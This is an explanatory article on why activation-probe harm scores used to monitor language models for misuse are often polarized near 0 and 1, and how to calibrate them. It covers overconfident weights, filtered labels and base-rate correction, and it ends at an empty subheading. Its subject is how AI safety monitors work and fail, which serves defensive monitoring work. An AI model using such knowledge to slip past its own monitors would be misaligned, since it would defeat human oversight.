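# Calibrating activation probes so that harm scores are graded

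## What a probe's harm score is

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state, as the model processes a text, to produce a number between 0 and 1. Companies that run language models use probes to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. The number is then called a harm score, and a high score can stop the model's answer or send the conversation to a slower and more expensive check. Often, almost all harm scores are near 0 or 1. Such polarized scores may be enough for a yes-or-no flag, but an operator can learn little from them about how likely a harm is or how bad it would be.

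A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation or hidden state. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation holds 8,192 numbers. An activation depends on both the token and the text before it, so the word "shot" has a different activation after "flu" than after "warning".

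*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe as a way to study networks that classify images. It compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without changing it. A developer freezes the network and trains only the probe. The paper also pointed out that a probe's labels need not be the categories the network predicts. Harm monitoring depends on this, because nobody trained Llama to output a harm score. If Llama's activations differ between harmful and harmless texts, a probe can still detect the difference.

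### From activation to score

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus one extra number called the bias. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h is the activation, w the weights, b the bias and d the length of the activation. The result z, called the logit, can be any number, positive or negative. For example, a toy activation of (2, −1, 0.5) with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and bias 0.5 gives a logit of 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.

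The sigmoid function then squeezes the logit into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 1 gives a score of 0.73. Inverting the formula gives z = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the text is harmful. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so moving the logit from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.88, while moving it from 6 to 8 raises it only from 0.998 to 0.9997. A text has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for pooling them into one score.

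To train a probe, a developer collects texts labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, with no values in between, runs them through the language model and stores the activations. An optimizer then adjusts the probe's weights and bias to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a harmful text and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful text that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, one that scores 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that scores 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so the optimizer cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

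In a linear probe, each number in the activation changes the logit by an amount that does not depend on the other numbers. A shallow nonlinear probe puts a small neural network before the final sum, so it can respond to combinations of numbers. It could, for example, count talk of breaking into a server as evidence of harm only when the text has no sign that the owner agreed to a test. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the company Reflection AI built a nonlinear probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters and a memory that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). These designs still end in a logit and a sigmoid, and both groups train on binary labels with cross-entropy.

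Probes need little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations while answering the user. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimated that one of their best probes on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 extra operations per token. A separate monitor built on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller language model, needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. In practice, probes can also slow the model's output because the serving software has to wait for the scores. Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users when their probe shared a processor with the language model, and 0.6% when it had its own.

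### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination and calibration are separate properties of a score. Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones, and it depends only on their order. Calibration is how well the score values match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it for a classifier's confidence in its own prediction: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Similarly, a harm score is calibrated if 80% of the texts that score 0.8 are harmful, and likewise for every other value.

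Suppose two probes score the same ten texts, five of them harmful.

| Number of texts | Harmful among them | Graded probe's score | Polarized probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Both probes put the texts in the same order, so they discriminate equally well. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn harmful text scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. Both probes have an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But their calibration is very different. The graded probe's scores exactly match how often the texts are harmful. The polarized probe gives 0.97 to two texts with a 50% chance of being harmful, and 0.01 to a group in which one text in four is harmful.

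Calibration alone is also of little use. Half of the ten texts are harmful, so a probe that gave every text a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish the harmful texts from the harmless ones.

A reliability diagram shows how closely a probe's scores match the observed frequency of harm. The horizontal axis is the score, and the vertical axis is the observed share of harmful texts. To draw one, an analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, say ten of equal width, and sorts the texts into them by score. Each bin that contains texts becomes one point, plotted at the average score of those texts and the share of them that are harmful. If the probe is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A point above the diagonal means that harm is more frequent than the scores imply, and a point below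 it means that harm is less frequent.

The graded probe has three points, all on the diagonal. The polarized probe has only two, one well above the diagonal at a score of 0.01 and a height of 0.25, and the other well below it at a score of about 0.98 and a height of 0.67. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so they plot a histogram of the scores next to it. The histogram matters when scores are polarized, because a point in the middle of the diagram may be based on only a few texts.

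Medical statisticians have more experience with this than people who work on AI monitoring. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models that estimate a patient's risk of deep vein thrombosis, a kind of blood clot. Their AUROCs all fell between 0.81 and 0.84, so by that measure they were nearly equivalent. Two of the models were well calibrated, but another overestimated the risk in parts of the range and a fourth underestimated it. According to *Calibration*, an article on clinical prediction, systematic reviews have found that researchers assess the calibration of such models far less often than their discrimination, which AUROC measures.

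### Calibration and threshold setting

An operator needs a cutoff to turn a score into an action. Threshold setting means choosing that cutoff to get a target false-alarm rate or a target balance between false alarms and misses. Papers on monitoring often call this step "calibrating", which can be confused with calibration in the statistical sense.

Alfano and colleagues, for example, describe their probe as "calibrated to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces". A trace is a record of a whole conversation, including the model's actions. Using labelled traces that the probe had not trained on, they chose cutoffs that at most 5% of the harmless ones would cross. On fresh test data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless traces. These are good results for a flag, but they don't show whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm. McKenzie and colleagues,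 by contrast, use "calibrated" in its statistical sense and plot their probes' scores against observed labels.

Among the ten texts, a cutoff of 0.6 on the graded probe flags the last four, and so does a cutoff of 0.98 on the polarized probe, so the hits and false alarms are the same. Threshold setting uses only the order of the scores, so it can succeed completely on a badly calibrated probe.

Calibration also doesn't determine the cutoff, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks. These weights are judgments about what Google can tolerate, and they can't be derived from the scores. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which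 deals with appendicitis in children, lists calibration and threshold selection among four ideas that people often conflate.

A cutoff's false-alarm rate is also specific to the data used to set the cutoff. When Alfano and colleagues applied their 5% cutoffs unchanged to 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56% of them. The new sessions were easier than the validation data, which the team had deliberately made challenging.

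### Three things a harm score could mean

The training labels determine what a probe's harm score is a probability of, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. People who read "harm: 0.7" may interpret it as any of three quantities.

A probe's harm score can be the probability that whoever labelled the data would count the text as harmful. A probe trained on binary labels estimates this probability. Alfano and colleagues label text with a language model that goes through a fixed series of questions about a cyber policy. McKenzie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and concede that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular interpretation of the concept.

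Another is severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if it happened. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters for Gemini models that give each category of harm separate scores for probability and severity, either of which can be high while the other is low. In one sample output, a blocked response scores 0.95 for the probability that it is dangerous content and 0.43 for severity. Another Google interface to the Gemini models blocks content based on probability alone. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might well think the second is more severe.

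Turning graded ratings into two training labels can also lose information about severity. To train a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. They labelled ratings of 1 to 3 as low and 8 to 10 as high, and discarded the rest. The probe's score therefore estimates the chance that a text belongs to the high class. Texts rated 8 and 10 had the same label, so training did not reward the probe for scoring the 10 higher.

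The remaining possibility is that the score is the share of judges who would call the text harmful. Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, has labels of this kind. Its toxicity value is the fraction of annotators who applied the label, according to the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives the example that a system might predict 70% for a comment that 7 of 10 people call toxic.

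The share of judges who would call a text harmful can differ from the probability that the text is labelled harmful, depending on how labels are assigned. If a single randomly chosen judge labels each text, a calibrated score of 0.7 means that on average 70% of judges would say "harmful". If the majority of a large panel of the same judges sets the label instead, a text that 70% of them call harmful will almost certainly be labelled 1, so its calibrated score should be close to 1.

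The share also depends on who the judges are. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Collecting more ratings does not remove such differences. *DICES Dataset* (2023) collects over 2.5 million safety ratings of only 1,340 conversations with AI systems and still reports many disagreements.

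The probability that a request is harmful differs from the severity of the harm, as two invented requests show. In the first, a user wants a cruel nickname for a classmate. Almost any harassment policy covers this, but the damage is small. In the second, a user asks a technical question about growing a dangerous pathogen. Suppose that 19 out of 20 people who send such a question are students or laboratory workers, that the twentieth is planning an attack, and that the labels record which is which. A perfectly calibrated binary probe might give the nickname request 0.99 and the pathogen question 0.05. Both scores would be correct, but an operator who reviewed requests from the highest score down would reach the nickname long before the question that might precede a mass killing.

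Calibration helps only partly in this case. A polarized probe might have given the pathogen question a negligible score of 0.001, which calibration would correct to 0.05. It can't raise the score further, because 0.05 is the true probability. Any increasing function applied to the scores also keeps the nickname at the top. And a rude joke with a 5% chance of counting as harassment has the same score as the pathogen question, so no function of the score can separate them. To do that, the operator needs a second number, an estimate of severity, which a probe can't learn from binary labels.

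## Why fitting a linear probe pushes scores toward 0 and 1

Fitting is one reason a linear probe can give polarized scores even when its labels are correct and many texts are hard to judge. The direction of the probe's weight vector determines how it ranks texts, and the vector's length determines how far the logits spread from 0. Doubling every weight and the bias turns a score of 0.73 into 0.88 and a score of 0.95 into 0.997, but the ranking stays the same. Training with cross-entropy tends to make the weight vector too long.

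### Separable training data

The activations that give a logit of exactly 0 form a flat boundary called a hyperplane. Training data are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the harmful texts on one side and all the harmless ones on the other. Once an optimizer has found weights and a bias that give every harmful text a positive logit and every harmless text a negative one, multiplying them by any number above 1 moves all the logits further from 0 in the right direction. This lowers the loss on every text, since the loss at logit z is log(1 + e^(−z)) for a harmful text and log(1 + e^z) for a harmless one. The loss approaches 0 as the multiplier grows but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimize it.

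Statisticians call this kind of fitting logistic regression and have known about the problem for decades. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates the classical result that a finite best fit exists only if the classes overlap, meaning that every hyperplane has at least one example on the wrong side.

In a one-dimensional example, all harmless training texts have an activation of −1, all harmful ones have an activation of +1, and the probe has a single weight w and no bias. The average loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). A new text has an activation of 0.3, somewhat nearer to the harmful texts than to the harmless ones.

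| Weight | Training loss | Score of the new text | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.57 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.82 | about 150 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.95 | about 22,000 |

All three probes classify the training texts perfectly. The training data contain no information about how often texts at 0.3 are harmful, yet the score there rises from near 0.5 to 0.95 as the weight grows.

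The last column assumes gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The weight w starts at 0, and with a step size of 1, each step adds 1 / (1 + e^w) to it. This amount shrinks almost exponentially as w grows, so w increases roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same holds in any number of dimensions. After t steps the weights are

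w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is a fixed vector and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ is that of the hyperplane with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest training examples. These examples determine the direction because, late in training, the loss on all the others is so small that they barely affect the next step. The length of ŵ is such that the nearest examples would have logits of +1 and −1. Training for ten times as many steps therefore adds about 2.3 to the size of their logits. The text at 0.3 gains about 0.7, which doubles its odds of being harmful according to the probe.

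The direction of the weights settles slowly, with an error that shrinks as 1 / log t, and the ranking and error rate settle too, but the length of the weights keeps growing. If the final hyperplane has even one held-out text on the wrong side, the loss on held-out data eventually rises as log t, because the probe's score for that text keeps moving toward the wrong extreme. Soudry and colleagues advise developers to keep training when this happens. They argue that the model is not getting worse, since only the length of the weights is increasing and the error rate may still be improving. This is good advice for a yes-or-no flag, but if an operator reads the scores as probabilities, the rising loss means those probabilities are getting worse.

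### Why activations are so often separable

The activations a probe reads have thousands of dimensions, and a developer often has only thousands of labelled texts. Requiring a logit of exactly +1 for every harmful text and −1 for every harmless one gives n linear equations in d unknowns, where n is the number of texts and d is the number of weights. If n is no larger than d and no text's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for any set of labels, even randomly assigned ones.

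The probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations are in this range, with about 8,000 training texts and 8,192 dimensions. Their Mean probe averages the activations of all tokens in a text and applies one set of weights to the average, so the counting argument applies to it directly. Their Attention probe has a second set of 8,192 weights, which determine how much each token counts. When these weights are all zero, every token counts equally and the probe becomes a Mean probe, so the Attention probe can separate any data that the Mean probe can. Leaving out the texts with middling stakes probably widened the gap between the classes further.

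The two classes can be separable, with no overlap, even when there are more texts than dimensions. Candès and Sur cite Thomas Cover's result that, in large datasets with labels assigned by coin toss, separation is almost certain with fewer than two texts per dimension and almost impossible with more. For 8,192 dimensions, the boundary is 16,384 texts. The boundary is higher when one class is rarer. If the labels are still random but 90% of them are the same, overlap requires about 3.9 texts per dimension, or some 32,000 texts. The boundary also rises when the activations predict the labels, and it grows without limit as the prediction becomes perfect. Candès and Sur assumed Gaussian features. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the result to elliptical distributions, a broader family. Real activations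 may not fit either assumption, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether real activations are linearly separable. They used six datasets, each labelled for one concept such as sarcasm or hate speech, and searched for a separating hyperplane at each of 28 layers of a language model. In 152 of 168 cases they found one that made no errors on the training examples, which proves those cases are separable. They call the test a diagnostic because the algorithm often stopped before converging. Some of the other 16 cases may also be separable, since a failed search doesn't rule it out.

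Separability is a poor guide to how confident a probe should be, as two of the datasets show. The training data were separable at 26 of the 28 layers for both Cities and the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. Gao and colleagues tested probes on held-out examples, using the best layer of each of six language models, and found accuracy of about 99% on Cities but only 74% to 79% on HateXplain. Scores near 0 and 1 would therefore be mostly justified on Cities, but a probe that gave only such scores on HateXplain would be confidently wrong about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

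### Inflated weights without separation

With enough labelled texts, the classes overlap and a finite best fit exists, but the weight vector still tends to be too long. Its direction is fitted to chance patterns in the training data as well as real ones, so the classes are further apart along that direction in the training data than in new data. The length that minimizes the training loss is therefore right only for the training data.

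Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, measured this in a simulation with 4,000 examples and 800 features. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average, although by a common rule of thumb five examples per feature should be enough to prevent this. If that were the only error, a text with a 70% chance of being harmful would score 0.78 and one with a 90% chance would score 0.96. The weights were also much noisier than the classical formula predicts, with a standard deviation of 4.75 instead of 2.66 for features that had no effect. As a result, many predictions were close to 0 even though the true probability was far from 0.

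Sur and Candès derived the inflation factor, so in principle a developer could divide it out. But their theory assumes independent features, no regularization and overlapping classes. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that the correction does not apply to separable data. The high-stakes probe has roughly one text per dimension, so it has no finite inflation factor.

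Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression can be overconfident even when data are plentiful and the model is exactly right. They assumed Gaussian features, labels drawn from a true logistic model and no regularization, and let the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d grow together, with n much larger than d. Every score above 0.5 is then too high by an amount roughly proportional to d/n and, by symmetry, every score below 0.5 is too low. Doubling the number of texts about halves the error in the scores, but they remain too extreme. Classical theory, which keeps d fixed while n grows, predicts that errors in either direction are about equally likely.

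Their formula separates two sources of error. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the fitted weights and θ the angle between them. For texts with a score of p, the true probability of harm is the average of

σ( (|w*| / |ŵ|) · cos θ · logit(p) + sin θ · |w*| · Z )

where σ is the sigmoid function, the bars denote length, logit(p) is the logit behind a score of p and Z is standard Gaussian noise. The first term shrinks the logit if the fitted weights are too long or point in the wrong direction. The second is the part of the truth that the probe misses. Above 0 the sigmoid bends downward, so averaging over this noise pulls the probability further toward 0.5.

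An error in the weights' direction is therefore enough to make a probe overconfident. Suppose the true and fitted weights both have length 2 but point 60 degrees apart. Only about 67% of the texts that the probe scores at 0.9 are harmful. To correct that score, a developer would have to shorten the fitted weights to about 0.7. Weights should be shorter when their direction is less accurate, but fitting without a penalty makes them longer.

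In simulations with 100 dimensions, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every sample size they tried, from 400 to 10,000 examples. They also fitted a five-class version to 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 features each, and it too was overconfident, even though photographs are far from Gaussian. A developer would need about 67,000 labelled texts to match that ratio of examples to features with an 8,192-dimensional probe.

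### Regularization as a hidden temperature

Most developers add another term to the cross-entropy loss, commonly an L2 (ridge) penalty equal to (λ/2) times the squared length of the weights. This penalty grows with the length of the weights, so a finite optimum exists even for separable data. The value of λ then determines how long the weights become.

In the one-dimensional example, a penalty of 0.27 gives a weight of 1, a penalty of 0.0013 gives 5 and a penalty of 0.0000045 gives 10. With these weights, the new text at 0.3 again scores 0.57, 0.82 and 0.95, although the probe classifies the same training texts correctly each time. The penalty acts like a temperature, a number that developers divide all the logits by after training to make the scores less extreme. A weight of 10 with a temperature of 2 gives the same scores as a weight of 5. In many dimensions, changing the penalty is only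 approximately equivalent to changing the temperature, because the penalty also changes the direction of the weights.

A penalty can also be too strong. With λ = 1, the weight in the example is 0.4 and the probe scores the harmful training texts at only 0.60, although every text at that point is harmful. In the method of Gao and colleagues, the penalty covers the weights but not the bias. An extremely strong penalty of this kind shrinks the weights almost to zero, so every text gets almost the same score, equal to the share of harmful texts in the training data.

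Early stopping also limits the length of the weights, because they grow with the number of training steps. McKenzie and colleagues trained for up to 200 epochs, or passes through the data, with an early-stopping setting of 50 epochs for most probes and 10 for one of them. Their learning rate started at 0.005 and fell during training. All of these settings affect how long the final weights are. Stopping when held-out cross-entropy is lowest favors a length that suits held-out data, but stopping when held-out accuracy is highest does not.

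The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If a developer multiplies all activations by 10, weights a tenth as long give the same logits, and their squared length is a hundredth of what it was, so the same λ penalizes those logits a hundredth as much. In the example, putting the classes at −10 and +10 and keeping λ at 0.27 raises the score of the corresponding new text, now at 3, from 0.57 to 0.79. So a λ that gives moderate scores at one layer may give extreme scores at another where the activations are larger. Gao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by standardizing each feature, subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation.

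RAPTOR also shows how a developer can set the logit scale unintentionally when choosing a penalty strength. For each combination of model, layer and concept, it tries 100 penalty strengths spanning a factor of a million. It keeps the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, or the strongest of these if several tie. It then refits the probe on the training and validation data together.

Accuracy depends only on whether each score is above or below 0.5, so multiplying all the logits by ten would not change it. The penalty that gives the most accurate direction may therefore leave the weight vector too long or too short for good calibration. Bai and colleagues note that the best penalty for accuracy may differ from the best one for calibration. RAPTOR's tie rule selects shorter weights, but only among penalties with exactly the same validation accuracy.

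This choice makes sense for RAPTOR, which is meant for steering, or changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is the probe's weights rescaled to length 1, so their original length doesn't affect it. But anyone who reused the probe for harm scores would be using a logit scale that nobody had checked.

The steering experiments suggest that this scale can be large. Gao and colleagues changed activations layer by layer until the probe's score was at least 0.9999 or at most 0.0001, depending on the direction of steering. For 17% to 46% of the combinations of layer and prompt, the score had already passed the target before they changed that layer's activations. Changes at earlier layers may explain some of these cases, so these percentages don't measure how often unaltered text gets such scores. Still, a score of 0.9999 corresponds to a logit of 9.2, and the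 penalty did not keep the logits below that.

### Nonlinear and difference-of-means probes

A shallow nonlinear probe ends in a linear layer, so the scaling argument applies to it as well. Once the probe classifies all its training texts correctly, multiplying the last layer's weights by any number above 1 lowers the loss. In a common two-layer design with ReLU units and no biases, doubling the weights of both layers multiplies the logit by four. A nonlinear probe can also curve its boundary around individual texts, so it can fit training data that no hyperplane separates. The Reflection AI probe can fit its training data far more flexibly than a linear probe can.

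Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to deep networks only in special cases, such as when just one layer is training and the pattern of active units no longer changes. In their experiment with a deep image classifier, the length of the last layer's weights roughly doubled between epochs 50 and 4,000, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the classifier became much more confident in its remaining mistakes.

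A difference-of-means probe doesn't need an optimizer. The developer subtracts the average activation of the harmless texts from that of the harmful ones and uses the result as the weights, with the boundary halfway between the two averages. The probe can then classify texts, but nothing in this procedure makes its output a probability. In the one-dimensional example, the difference is 2, so the text at 0.3 has an output of 0.6, which the sigmoid turns into 0.65. If the developer multiplies the activations by 10, the difference becomes 20 and the output becomes 60, which the sigmoid turns into almost exactly 1.

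The raw difference between the class means has the right scale only under special conditions, such as when the two classes are equally common and both Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Gao and colleagues used a difference-of-means probe as a baseline and did not fit a scale, since they needed only its decisions and its direction. Its direction was more stable than RAPTOR's when they removed some of the training data, but the probe was about 4 percentage points less accurate at the best layer. A developer who wants harm scores from a difference-of-means probe has to fit the scale separately on labelled data.

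### How far the theory applies to regularized probes

Several assumptions behind the predicted overconfidence do not hold for the probes that companies and researchers train. An L2 penalty stops the weights from growing without limit. The logarithmic growth law applies to gradient descent with a constant step size, but McKenzie and colleagues used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and also shrinks the weights during training. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, on which AdamW is based, did not converge to the direction with the largest margin. The results on overlapping classes also assume no penalty and labels that come from a true logistic model. No one has shown that GPT-4o's ratings of high-stakes conversations follow such a model.

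Cross-entropy on separable data always favors longer weights, and only the penalty, the stopping rule and the units of the activations limit their length. The scores will be too extreme if these limits are loose, but can be too moderate if they are tight. The formula of Bai and colleagues covers both cases, since it holds for any weights when the features are Gaussian. In the example with the 60-degree angle, a score of 0.9 would be too low if the weights were shorter than 0.7.

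On a reliability diagram, an overconfident probe's points lie below the diagonal for scores above 0.5 and above it for scores below 0.5. McKenzie and colleagues instead found curves that were mostly above the diagonal across the whole range, so their probes generally underestimated the stakes. Their test datasets differ a good deal from the synthetic training texts. Weights that are too large cannot explain this pattern on their own. The logits seem instead to be shifted down by some amount. Dividing them by a temperature would not correct the shift, because a logit of 0 would stay at 0 and its score would stay at 0.5.

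## How labels, class balance and pooling over tokens distort the score

Weights that are too long stretch a probe's logits away from 0. Even if the weights have the right length, three choices can distort the scores: which texts the developer labels and keeps, how many of them are harmful, and how the probe combines many tokens into one score.

### Labels with the middle removed

McKenzie and colleagues wanted unambiguous labels, so they discarded texts that GPT-4o rated 4 to 7 for stakes, along with texts for which it rated its confidence below 8 on a scale of 1 to 10. One discarded text is a remark that honesty about an error matters more than a hollow achievement, and another describes journalists checking claims about an organic farming project. A high or low label for either would be nearly arbitrary, and arbitrary labels add noise to the probe's weights.

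The filter also changes what the score estimates. Cross-entropy training fits the score to the share of high labels among training texts with similar activations. After filtering, these are only the texts rated 1 to 3 or 8 to 10, so the ideal score is

P(rated 8–10) / (P(rated 8–10) + P(rated 1–3))

Suppose that among all texts with a certain activation, 5% are rated 1 to 3, 75% are rated 4 to 7 and 20% are rated 8 to 10. The ideal score is 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.8, although only one in five of these texts is high-stakes. The score doesn't show that most of them are rated 4 to 7. A score of 0.5 is just as uninformative, since it could come from texts that are nearly all rated 4 to 7 or from an even mixture of texts rated 1 to 3 and texts rated 8 to 10.

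McKenzie and colleagues filtered their test sets in the same way, though an appendix gives the confidence cutoff there as 6. Test sets filtered this way can't reveal the problem. In the example, 80% of the texts that survive the filter are high-stakes, so the point at 0.8 on a reliability diagram lies exactly on the diagonal. On unfiltered traffic, the same point would be at a height of 0.2. The probes' average AUROC of about 0.92 on the test sets has the same limitation, because it measures how well they separate clear high-stakes texts from clear low-stakes ones.

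If activations closely reflect the stakes, the filter may leave a range of activations with no training texts. Scores in that range then depend mainly on the length of the weight vector, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, so texts with middling stakes may get either moderate or extreme scores.

Texts that are clearly high-stakes or low-stakes also tend to contain words that give the label away. A classifier that only counts words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, treating "emergency" and "crisis" as signs of high stakes and "minor" and "simple" as signs of low stakes. McKenzie and colleagues removed the texts with the most telling words, but some of the effect remained. Their probe classified a question about using emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, and switched to low-stakes when they deleted "emergency". A filter that keeps only clear cases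 probably removes many texts in which an alarming word describes a mild situation, and training on those texts could have reduced the word's influence.

### Disagreement behind a binary label

People disagree even about texts that pass the filter. In the McKenzie paper, the main contributors rated 20 texts from each of the six test datasets on the same 1-to-10 scale, with two raters per text. The two ratings differed by 1.69 points on average. With the scale split at 5 to get binary labels, the raters agreed on 77.6% of the texts. Agreement was lowest, at 58%, on Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts that often require cultural background knowledge. The samples are small, so the overall agreement figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

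Individual raters agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other. McKenzie and colleagues cite this in support of GPT-4o's labels. We would also expect roughly this result if GPT-4o usually gave the majority view. Suppose that, for any given text, 87% of possible raters would choose the same one of two labels. Two random raters would then agree with probability 0.87² + 0.13², or 77%, but each would agree with the majority 87% of the time. Scores calibrated to the majority labels would still be near 0 or 1 for these texts, even though 13% of raters would disagree with each label.

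Alfano and colleagues also leave doubtful cases unlabeled. They divide each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation, and a language model works through their policy questions for each chunk. If an answer is uncertain, the model moves to more specific questions or explores both branches. The chunk gets a label only if all the remaining possible outcomes agree. Unlabeled chunks provide context for later ones, but the team excludes them from the training loss and the evaluation.

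This rule leaves only 99 of the 117,290 chunks of user requests and model assistance in the test data without a label, so nearly every hard case stays in the data with a label of exactly 0 or 1. Unlike the high-stakes probe, this probe is trained on middling chunks, but only with the 0 or 1 that the labeling procedure gives them. If the procedure labels them consistently, extreme scores can be well calibrated to those labels even where human experts disagree.

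The same procedure labeled the test data, so its mistakes are treated as correct labels there. At the 5% false-alarm setting, the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.80% of the chunks in wholly harmless ones. The researchers read some of these flagged chunks from harmful conversations, and many appeared to contain harmful content, so some of the apparent false alarms are probably labeling errors.

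### Correcting for a changed base rate

Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, but developers train on large numbers of them so that the probe has enough examples. This changes the scores by an amount that follows from Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, the rule is

P(harmful | h) / P(harmless | h) = [p(h | harmful) / p(h | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)]

where h is the activation and π is the base rate, the share of texts that are harmful. The first factor on the right compares how common the activation is in each class. If each class looks the same in training and in use, only the second factor changes. Taking logarithms and subtracting the training version from the new one gives

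z_new = z_train + log(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − log(π_train / (1 − π_train))

The correction adds the difference in prior log-odds to every logit. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula for two classes. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives a version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

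Suppose a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, then uses it where one request in 1,000 is harmful. The log odds of harm are log(1) = 0 in the training data and log(0.001 / 0.999) = −6.9 in use, so the correction subtracts 6.9 from each logit. A score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, which becomes −4.7, giving a corrected score of about 0.009. The odds at that score fall from nine harmful texts per harmless one to nine per 999.

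| Score with equal classes | Corrected for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

Scores that look almost identical near 1 therefore correspond to very different risks, and errors in the length of the weights become more serious. Suppose a text should have a logit of 4 under equal classes, but the weights are twice as long as they should be and give it 8. The two scores are 0.982 and 0.9997 before the shift, and 5% and 75% after it. The shift can't correct the length of the weights, so a developer has to do that separately.

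The training base rate in the formula has to reflect any weights in the loss as well as the number of texts in each class. In Alfano and colleagues' training data, 22% of the labeled chunks are harmful, but the loss gives the two classes equal total weight, so the probe's scores correspond to a base rate of about 50%. Elkan notes that a developer can change the effective class balance by weighting examples or by adding and removing them.

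The correction adds the same number to every logit, so it doesn't change the ranking, and a developer can make it by changing the probe's bias. It matters when someone reads the score as a probability. For example, the test sets of McKenzie and colleagues are half high-stakes, so scores that were perfectly calibrated there would be much too high where high-stakes conversations are rare. An operator who sets a cutoff on real traffic to get a certain false-alarm rate doesn't need the correction.

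Class balance probably doesn't explain why their probes underestimated the stakes even on those test sets. GPT-4o wrote the training texts in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, so the training and test sets should have had similar proportions of high-stakes texts.

#### When the classes themselves change

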